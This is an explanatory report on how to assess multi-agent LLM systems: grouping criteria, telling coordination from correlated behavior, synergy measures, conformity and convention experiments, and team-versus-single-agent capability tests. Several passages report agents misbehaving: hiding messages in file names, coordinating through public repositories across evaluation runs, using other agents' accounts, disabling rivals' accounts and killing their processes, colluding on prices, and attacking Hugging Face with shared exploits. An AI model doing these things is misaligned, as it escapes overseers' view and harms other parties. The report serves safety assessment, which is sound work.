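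A group's behavior can also depend on how many agents it has. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which randomly paired agents score points for choosing the same word. When the words were "straight" and "gay", a single agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. For each model and pair of words, groups above a certain size always reached the same outcome. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, so an assessor who tests 20 agents instead of 2,000 may report the wrong outcome.

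Tests of single agents are still useful for studying groups. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible short history of play, then used those records to simulate large groups with less computation. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real models. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes the usual safety methods as "pointwise" because they govern how one instance responds to one input. A better test would put a member in the situations its group will create. Even that test can miss properties that belong only to the group. For example, a group may resist correction even though none of its members does.

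### Six ways to draw the boundary

The easiest criterion to apply is whether the agents run the same model. It groups agents that are likely to make the same mistakes. But it also groups huge numbers of instances that never interact, and it splits up any team whose members run models from different developers.

Assessors could also group agents that share a communication channel. But agents may find channels nobody knows about, as OpenAI's agents did when they left messages in file names. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set it up again. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. An assessor working from a list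 of official channels would have treated each run as separate.

Agents that never exchange a message can still affect each other by using the same limited resources. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of agents from different developers, in cars, phones and drones, that compete for charging slots, bandwidth and traffic priority. Grouping agents by shared resources misses those that coordinate without sharing any, such as sales agents at different firms that all raise their prices. Applied loosely, it would also put most agents in one group, because they use the same internet.

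A common task is a natural criterion for grouping agents that somebody designed as a team, but it misses agents working against one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed their rivals' processes. Because their tasks differed, this criterion would put the three instances in separate groups, and each, assessed alone, would probably have seemed to be programming diligently.

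The advantage of grouping agents by owner is that somebody is responsible for the whole group and can change it. But *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, concludes that security depends on how hostile influence crosses the boundaries between the parties that agents act for, and on what data and authority remain within reach. An assessor who examines only one company's agents would miss influence that crosses those boundaries.

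The last criterion is mutual influence, which also defines a multi-agent system. An assessor can test for it by changing what one agent does and seeing whether the others respond. This criterion includes rivals, agents with different owners, and agents that use hidden channels. However, influence comes in degrees, so the assessor needs a cut-off. The criterion also leaves out agents that act alike but never affect one another. If thousands of copies of one model all stopped work in response to the same news report, a company that relied on them would be in trouble whether or not the copies had been in contact.

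Mutual influence therefore seems the best starting point for grouping agents, with a separate check for agents that share a model or a situation. An assessor could begin with a particular harm, such as a halt to a company's deliveries, and ask which agents could cause it together. The assessor could then add agents linked to those by influence, even if they have different owners, until adding more no longer changes the result. If the result keeps changing, the assessor should report the range of results.

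An assessor can know that two agents influence each other without knowing what kind of relationship they have. Critch and Krueger called in 2020 for research on how to classify and detect relationships between AI systems, because the labels "cooperative" and "competitive" are too coarse. They give the example of Alice, who insists on reviewing a newsletter before Bob sends it out, although Bob thinks this is unnecessary. Alice may doubt Bob's judgment, or she may trust it and only want others to know that she approved the newsletter. They could disagree about the review and still want exactly the same thing for the newsletter.

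Critch and Krueger argue that an institution deploying several powerful systems would need to understand how the systems relate to one another well enough to be confident about what they would do together. Separate developers would also need to keep track of how their systems interact. In one of their scenarios, a war between AI systems makes the Earth uninhabitable for people, although the developers never intended the war or expected it to be so intense. If developers had a method for detecting violent relationships between systems early, they could have time to recall them.

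They think the research would be useful whatever the result. If the relationships turned out to be manageable, AI systems might keep one another in check. If they were too complex to make safe, researchers could advise the world to build at most one very powerful system, or none.

Relationships between agents can also change quickly. Anthropic ran its software conflict 120 times with each model and let each run last four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled. An assessor who looked only at the first hour could have classified some future partners as enemies. Critch and Krueger accept that researchers can learn by building multi-agent systems and then studying them, but warn that this will become less safe as AI systems approach prepotence. They want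 a theory, perhaps based on game theory or economics, that would still apply to new kinds of AI.

### Telling coordination from correlated behavior

Correlated behavior is similar action by agents that share a model or a situation, and it requires no communication. Anthropic often saw it in the experiments it described in August 2026. In one, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same moment to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

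Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context. When all of these are the same, the agents tend to do the same thing, even if they have a vast number of options. This is different from coordination. The agents that chose the same branch name, for example, would probably have chosen different names or agreed to share one branch if they had coordinated.

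Correlated behavior can still do damage. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

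The most direct way to tell coordination from correlated behavior is to give the agents the same instructions but run each one in isolation. If 18 out of 30 still choose the same name, contact was not the cause. If the similarity disappears, the agents were responding to one another. The assessor can also leave the agents connected, change one agent's behavior, and see whether the others follow.

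Matching prices are harder to interpret, because identical sellers with identical costs might choose the same price independently. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board. A more informative test would be to post an unusual price on the board and see whether the other agents copied it. An assessor can do this in an experiment, but detecting collusion among agents already in use is harder.

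If many AI agents suddenly start to misbehave, the cause affects how people should respond. Anderson describes two ways this could happen. The behavior might spread from agent to agent, in which case blocking their messages should help. Or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code base, might trigger the same behavior in all of them. Blocking messages would then achieve little, and using a variety of models would probably help more.

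Real incidents can involve both shared inclinations and influence between agents. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, which suggests that the agents influenced one another. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may have shared an inclination to cheat that the messages then strengthened.

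### Measuring synergy

Sometimes an assessor can't run an experiment and has only a record of what the agents did. Information theory offers a way to analyze such a record. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the values $x$ and $y$ occur together. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y)$. Every logarithm is then zero, and so is the mutual information. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

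Synergy is information about an outcome that can be obtained from several agents together but not from any one of them. In the simplest case, agents A and B each toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1. The outcome $Y$ is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| A | B | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
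| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who knows only that A is 0 has learned nothing about the outcome, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the formula, each combination of A and $Y$ has probability 1/4, which is exactly 1/2 × 1/2, so $I(A;Y) = 0$. The same is true of B. But someone who knows both bits knows the outcome for certain. Each row of the table has probability 1/4, and the fraction inside the logarithm is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 × 1/2) = 2. Therefore

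$$I(A,B;Y) = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

This bit is entirely synergy. Suppose instead that A and B both copy the same coin toss, and the outcome is the result of that toss. Either one alone then supplies the full bit, and the two together supply no more. This is called redundancy, and agents that all choose the same branch name are closer to this case.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's numbers, and they didn't know the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If each agent responds to "too high" by lowering its number by 10, the total falls by 100 and may now be far too low, so the total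 swings back and forth. To succeed, the agents have to respond in different but complementary ways.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third prompt, which Riedl calls a theory-of-mind prompt, added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

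One of Riedl's measures was the synergy between two agents' current numbers as a predictor of what both would do next. Another concerned the group as a whole:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s number was from an equal share of the target. $S$ is positive if the group's current error contains more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's number contains separately. Redundancy lowers the score because the sum counts shared information once for each agent that has it. For the two agents that copied one coin toss, the equivalent calculation gives 1 − 2 = −1. A group can therefore have some synergy and still get a negative score.

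Short games provide few observations, and estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high. To guard against this, Riedl compared the real records with scrambled ones. One method shuffled the guesses among the agents, which destroyed any stable roles. The other shifted the agents' records in time, preserving each agent's own pattern but breaking its alignment with the others.

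Both measures were significantly above zero with all three prompts. However, when each group was tested individually at the 5% significance level, only about 3.5% passed the test based on the group's error, and chance alone could produce that many. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an assessor with one group to judge couldn't yet rely on this test.

The prompts did change how the agents coordinated. With the theory-of-mind prompt, but not with the others, the numbers of any three agents typically helped predict the group's next error. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair made almost no difference to the prediction, so Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the group's total. Agents developed more distinct roles when they had personas, and more still with the theory-of-mind prompt.

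The groups were about equally successful with all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which makes sense if a team needs a shared aim as well as different contributions. Riedl found similar evidence of synergy with three other capable models, while a small Llama model mostly kept swinging back and forth.

Riedl used only one task and did not test whether groups outperform a single agent, so the results don't establish a collective capability. Synergy alone doesn't imply one either, since the two coin tosses have perfect synergy but no abilities. Synergy is more useful for deciding which agents to assess as one group, because it suggests that an assessor who studied them one at a time would miss information.

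### Spontaneous agreement and the majority force

Agents that all do the same thing can have leverage without much synergy, as in a strike, so it also helps to know how many agents can agree without a leader. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested this with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. The procedure was like that of the later conformity experiments, except that the agents chose between two meaningless options, the letters "k" and "z". The researchers kept swapping the letters at random so that a model's bias toward one could not decide the result. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody asked them to agree.

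Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports the first. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses at random. Suppose that 75% of the agents support the first option, so that $m = 0.5$. If $\beta$ is 1, the next agent has a 73% chance of choosing that option, and the majority tends to shrink. If $\beta$ is 2, the chance is 88%, and the majority tends to grow. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$, below which the group stays close to an even split.

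Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even when all the others agree, an agent has a small chance of choosing differently, roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents, about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ of them will do so each time everyone has had a turn. This number is below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The threshold for the majority force is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most of the models, the force also weakened as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the force has fallen to the threshold. Above that size, the time needed for full agreement grows exponentially, so in practice groups don't reach it.

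In 20 trials with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The estimated critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. For comparison, informal human groups usually have at most 150 to 300 members, though that limit is disputed and concerns lasting relationships, which these agents did not have.

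*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026. The University of Konstanz's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives a limit of about 1,000 agents for the best models. But *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown. The measured time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. These models are now old, and if the trend has continued, current models could agree in larger groups.

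These agents had no work to divide and nothing to gain from either letter, so their agreement on one does not amount to a shared goal. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. A strike would be much harder to coordinate, because some of the agents might serve their users better by continuing to work.

Most real choices mean something to the model, so it also has a leaning of its own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues included this in their 2026 experiments on conformity by adding a term $h$ for the leaning:

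$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta(m+h)) + 1\right]$$

A group can stay stuck on the opinion its members lean against if $\beta$ is above 1 and the size of $h$ is less than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, this limit is about 0.27. An agent with that leaning would choose its preferred opinion 74% of the time if the others were evenly split. With $\beta = 3$, the limit is 0.43, and an agent with that leaning would do so 93% of the time. So a group of strong conformists can remain stuck on one opinion even if each member would almost always choose the other when there was no majority to follow.

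De Marzo and colleagues found that over 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. The models answered with little or no reasoning. Agents that reasoned more, or had evidence about which opinion was right, might conform less.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents that remember past encounters can develop conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the word-matching game described earlier, usually with 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. Paired agents gained 100 points each if their letters matched and lost 50 each if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger population. Even so, every population settled on a single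 letter, within about 15 rounds per agent for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when a single agent had no preference between them. In a game with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By its third encounter, it chose M 56.3% of the time because of how the model responded to particular histories. After two mismatches, one sequence of letters led it to choose M 85% of the time, while the mirror-image sequence led it to choose Q only 45% of the time. Other agents then met M more often, which strengthened the tendency. The model already had this bias, but a test without any history could not detect it.

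In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions emerged from the interaction. They argue that the models may recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. They also object that agents keep only the last word that matched, which makes agreement almost automatic.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that local agreement doesn't guarantee general agreement. If every pair held on to the first word that worked, different pairs would get stuck on different words. When they asked several models about the game, every response described two players rather than a population. Memorized knowledge also doesn't easily explain why different models favor different letters. The reply is persuasive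 about these biases but less so about convergence itself, since a simple habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure might produce much of it. A group that converges from memory has still converged, so the data leakage objection matters more to an assessor when predicting what agents will do in situations that don't resemble a well-known game.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could overturn a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%. The result depended heavily on the convention as well as the model, because a letter that the group tended to favor was harder to dislodge. An assessor therefore could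 not treat any one percentage as safe for every model and convention.

A change in a group's opinion can outlast the agents that caused it. In the conformity experiments, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the question of gender and biological sex, the group kept its new opinion after they left, although none of its members remembered them. On the question of renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers added and removed 225 such agents. For some opinions, fixed agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change the group's opinion. Assessors should therefore also find out which agents used to belong to a group, because those agents may have determined how it behaves now.

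## Measuring what a group can do beyond its members

After deciding which agents form a group, an assessor needs to find out whether the group can do anything its members can't. Many published results don't show this, because the group also had more tokens, more time or better tools than the single agent it beat. A fair test holds those things equal and covers groups of several sizes, since five agents may perform quite differently from five hundred.

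### The procedure

The assessor starts by choosing a task that bears on prepotence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, suggests looking for harmful strategies that many systems could pursue more easily than one. Its examples are simultaneous attacks that leave developers no time to respond, strikes by systems that run infrastructure, and research that pools the intelligence of many systems. Performance tests are best suited to the research example. Nobody can safely test the harmful research itself, so the assessor needs a substitute task, such as finding flaws in software or solving open problems in mathematics. People should be able to check the answers, and a single agent should often fail, because a group has almost no room to improve on an agent that already scores 95%.

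The equal-budget comparison tests a group against one agent, or against unconnected agents, with the same total tokens, time or money. Matching tokens shows whether teamwork uses computing efficiently. Matching time shows what a group could do before people had a chance to react, and matching money shows what an attacker could buy. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* describes a choice between giving the whole budget to one agent (scaling up) and spreading it over many (scaling out).

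The assessor should test the group against a single agent and against the same number of unconnected agents. Beating the single agent shows that the group gained from dividing the work, while beating the unconnected agents shows that it gained from communication.

A team and a single agent can be given equal token budgets and still use different amounts. Tran and Kiela counted only "thinking" tokens, leaving out prompts and final answers. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, a single agent's visible reasoning stopped growing well short of the requested budget, while a team produced more of it because it called the model several times. The size of the budget also mattered. On average across their models and question sets, teams of debating agents scored 37% and single agents 29% with 100 thinking tokens, but with 500 the teams scored 38% and the single agents 39%. Tran and Kiela discount the smaller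 budget because neither side could do useful reasoning with it. An assessor should therefore record how many tokens each side actually used and try more than one budget.

The assessor then varies the number of agents. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the quality of dangerous research as the number of AI systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the total budget is fixed, each agent gets less as the group grows. With 30 million tokens, 10 agents get 3 million each, but 1,000 agents get only 30,000 each, which may run out before an agent has finished reading the code it must examine. It is therefore worth running one series with a fixed total, to measure efficiency, and another with a fixed budget per agent, to measure how much more the group can do as it grows.

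Finally, the assessor plots the results and looks at whether the curve flattens. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the outputs of groups of $N_1$ and $N_2$ agents, the slope between them on logarithmic axes is

$$b = \frac{\ln(Y_2/Y_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

Suppose each agent has the same budget, and groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 find 20, 120 and 400 flaws. On a log-log chart, the slope is 0.78 for the first tenfold increase and 0.52 for the second, so the curve is still rising but flattening. A slope of 1 would mean that output grows in proportion to the number of agents. A slope above 1 would mean that each new agent makes the others more productive, which would be strong evidence of a collective capability. The assessor should plot unconnected agents on the same chart. Their curve tends to flatten because they keep finding the same flaws, and a widening gap between the two curves would mean that communication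 matters more in larger groups.

### Anthropic's search for software flaws

An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 shows how much a group's measured advantage depends on the comparison. Anthropic asked 45 agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same prompt. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that had no contact with one another and directed each one to a particular section of code.

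The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The unconnected agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

| Measure | Swarm | Unconnected agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

The total number of flaws found is the least informative comparison, because the swarm used about four times as many tokens as the unconnected agents. The swarm still found three times as many flaws per token. But Anthropic had told the unconnected agents to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside them. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

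The last row of the table assumes that half of the swarm's finds were in the core, and it fits Anthropic's judgment. If flaws turn up at random, a count of 21 is compatible with a true rate of about 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. However, the swarm's rate in this row also counts tokens that its agents spent outside the core. If the agents spent half of their tokens there, the swarm's rate inside the core was also 9.9, and its threefold advantage returns. An assessor would need to know how many tokens the swarm spent inside and outside the core to settle the matter.

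The swarm's agents, unlike the unconnected ones, could also search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, which might have helped them even without a forum. People had already divided the code among the unconnected agents, which kept them from duplicating one another's work. The experiment therefore compares agents that coordinated themselves with agents that people coordinated in advance.

A better test of communication would add a comparison group of 45 agents with the same 27 million tokens and permission to search all 15 projects, but no forum. Many of these agents would probably find the same flaws, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. The difference between their total and the swarm's would measure the forum's value.

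Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The unconnected agents missed most of the swarm's 266 finds, but the swarm found 12 of their 21. The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample twice and counting how many animals turn up both times. The same calculation here, with about 133 swarm finds in the core, gives 133 × 21 ÷ 12, or about 230 findable flaws, of which the two methods together had found about 140. The true total is probably higher, because both methods will tend to catch the easy ones.

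That estimate fits another of Anthropic's observations, that the swarm found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout its run. With more tokens, the swarm would probably have found more. A test with 45 agents can't show whether more agents would have helped. The choice of model clearly made a difference, since a similar swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

The agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts such coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated search. Anderson gives reasons to think the experiment already understates how much coordination can help an attacker. An agent can find a flaw in one piece of code by examining only that piece, but a real attack may require combining several flaws. One agent might prompt another to check its section for a matching weakness. Working in parallel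 also lets attackers do more before defenders respond. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used exploits that others had shared, and Anderson thinks they might otherwise have failed.

### When agents depend on one another

If one agent in the flaw search missed something, the others could carry on, but in most large projects one agent's mistake can disrupt the others' work. To study such a project, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It tried five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which kinds, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive.

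The prompts made little difference to the quality of the games, which were all bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. But the swarms worked in very different ways. Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, which is near zero if an agent works only on files that no other agent touches, and near one if it mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files.

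Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they merged few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both groups left most of them unresolved. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their work.

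Opus 4.8's agents mostly avoided the need to coordinate, but an assessor who plotted only merged changes would have concluded that they coordinated well. The quality of the finished game is a better measure of ability, and by that measure none of the swarms showed much. But the smallest swarm had 10 agents, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one agent using the same number of tokens would have built a better or worse game.

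In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to combine information to choose between two options, such as two investments or two job candidates. Anthropic gave all four agents facts that favored the worse option, and gave individual agents other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Psychologists have long used this design, called a hidden profile, to study why committees talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

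Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

Every group did badly compared with the fully informed agent. But a member with only its own facts would probably have chosen the worse option, and by that standard the Mythos 5 groups had a collective capability. The right comparison depends on whether a single agent could ever see all the facts. If a company's permissions prevent that, the group's 85% is the relevant figure. An assessor who had tested only the other models might have concluded that groups of agents can't pool information reliably, and would have been wrong about Mythos 5.

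### Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Groups and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total computation. In "independent" groups, the agents had no contact, and a final step only joined their answers. "Centralized" groups had an orchestrator, "decentralized" groups debated among themselves, and "hybrid" groups combined the two. The table gives average success rates across the models.

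| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
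| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and structures, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results included an 81% improvement and a 70% decline. Records of the agents' actions help explain both. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stones and finished. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, although a search was instantaneous, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

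Nobody compared or voted on the independent groups' answers, which put those groups at a disadvantage. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence about unconnected agents in general.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task that they checked for software fixing and command-line work. But all 260 combinations in the study come from only six sets of tasks, and when they allowed for this, the statistical term from which they derived the threshold was no longer significant. Decentralized groups also did slightly better than single agents at office work, where the single agents succeeded 63% of the time. The threshold is a reasonable guess about where groups are less likely to help, but an assessor shouldn't skip a group test just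 because one agent already does well.

The budgets were also very small, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns $T$ (rounds of reasoning and response) grew faster than the number of agents $n$:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

A single agent took about 7 turns, with some 670 tokens for each. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, or about 31 tokens per turn, barely enough for a sentence or two. For 100 agents, far outside the range that Kim and colleagues studied, it would leave less than one token per turn. They conclude that under a fixed budget, agents in groups larger than three or four have too little capacity for reasoning. That is probably right for budgets of this size, but an assessor can't infer from it what happens when each agent has millions of tokens.

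Kim and colleagues plotted performance against group size, up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized groups peaked at a smaller size, and centralized groups gained little beyond five agents. They regard the behavior of much larger collectives as an open question.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

OpenAI has since used a group about a thousand times larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first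 agents started. Agents working on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

This is very strong evidence of reach, because an organization with this system and a few million dollars could solve within four days a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. It is harder to judge whether this is evidence of a collective capability, because OpenAI's account includes neither a single-agent baseline nor a test of unconnected agents.

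An equal-token baseline with one agent would not have been practical. One agent running at the same speed would need about a century to use as many tokens as 10,000 agents use in 88 hours. If people care about what AI systems can do before anyone responds, that speed alone makes the group more capable than its members, but unconnected agents might have been just as fast. The agents sent roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens they produced, or about three messages per agent per hour, so they evidently did most of their work separately. The messages could still have been decisive if one agent's partial result kept thousands of others from pursuing a dead end.

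OpenAI's researchers also contributed. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to others, including the group that succeeded. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. This one run can't show how much the agents, the researchers and the model's further training each contributed to the result.

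OpenAI also says it can't rule out that its models benefited from de-identified data from the work of two mathematicians who were using its products to study related problems. It considers this unlikely and notes that the proofs differ significantly. If the models did benefit, the result would make the swarm look more capable than it was.

OpenAI could have learned more by also running the same model as 100 agents, and as 10,000 agents that couldn't message each other, for 88 hours each. The developer would have to run these tests, because the model is not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Smaller problems would make the tests practical. The Euler effort took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, so a developer could try 1, 10 and 100 agents on several problems of that size.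 The problems would have to be unsolved, because a model might already have learned published proofs.

### Group tests in developers' system cards

In August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards, the reports developers publish about the abilities and risks of new models, hardly tested groups. The exceptions he named were the card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, also included a group result. According to figures collected by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a group on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%.

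Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the most detailed of these tests. Teams of 5 or 10 agents, each with one agent as leader, worked on BrowseComp with the same tools and instructions. In another arrangement, a lead agent could create any number of subagents, each of which saw only the leader's instructions. The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent, and so made about a third fewer errors.

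Five agents were also 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, and ten were 5.9 times as fast. The figure for five agents is higher than Amdahl's law allows for a job of fixed size, probably because the job's size was not fixed. Each team member had a limit of 1 million tokens and so had to stop sooner. Going from five agents to ten barely increased the speed, but it raised the score and the cost. Speed can therefore level off as a team grows while accuracy is still rising.

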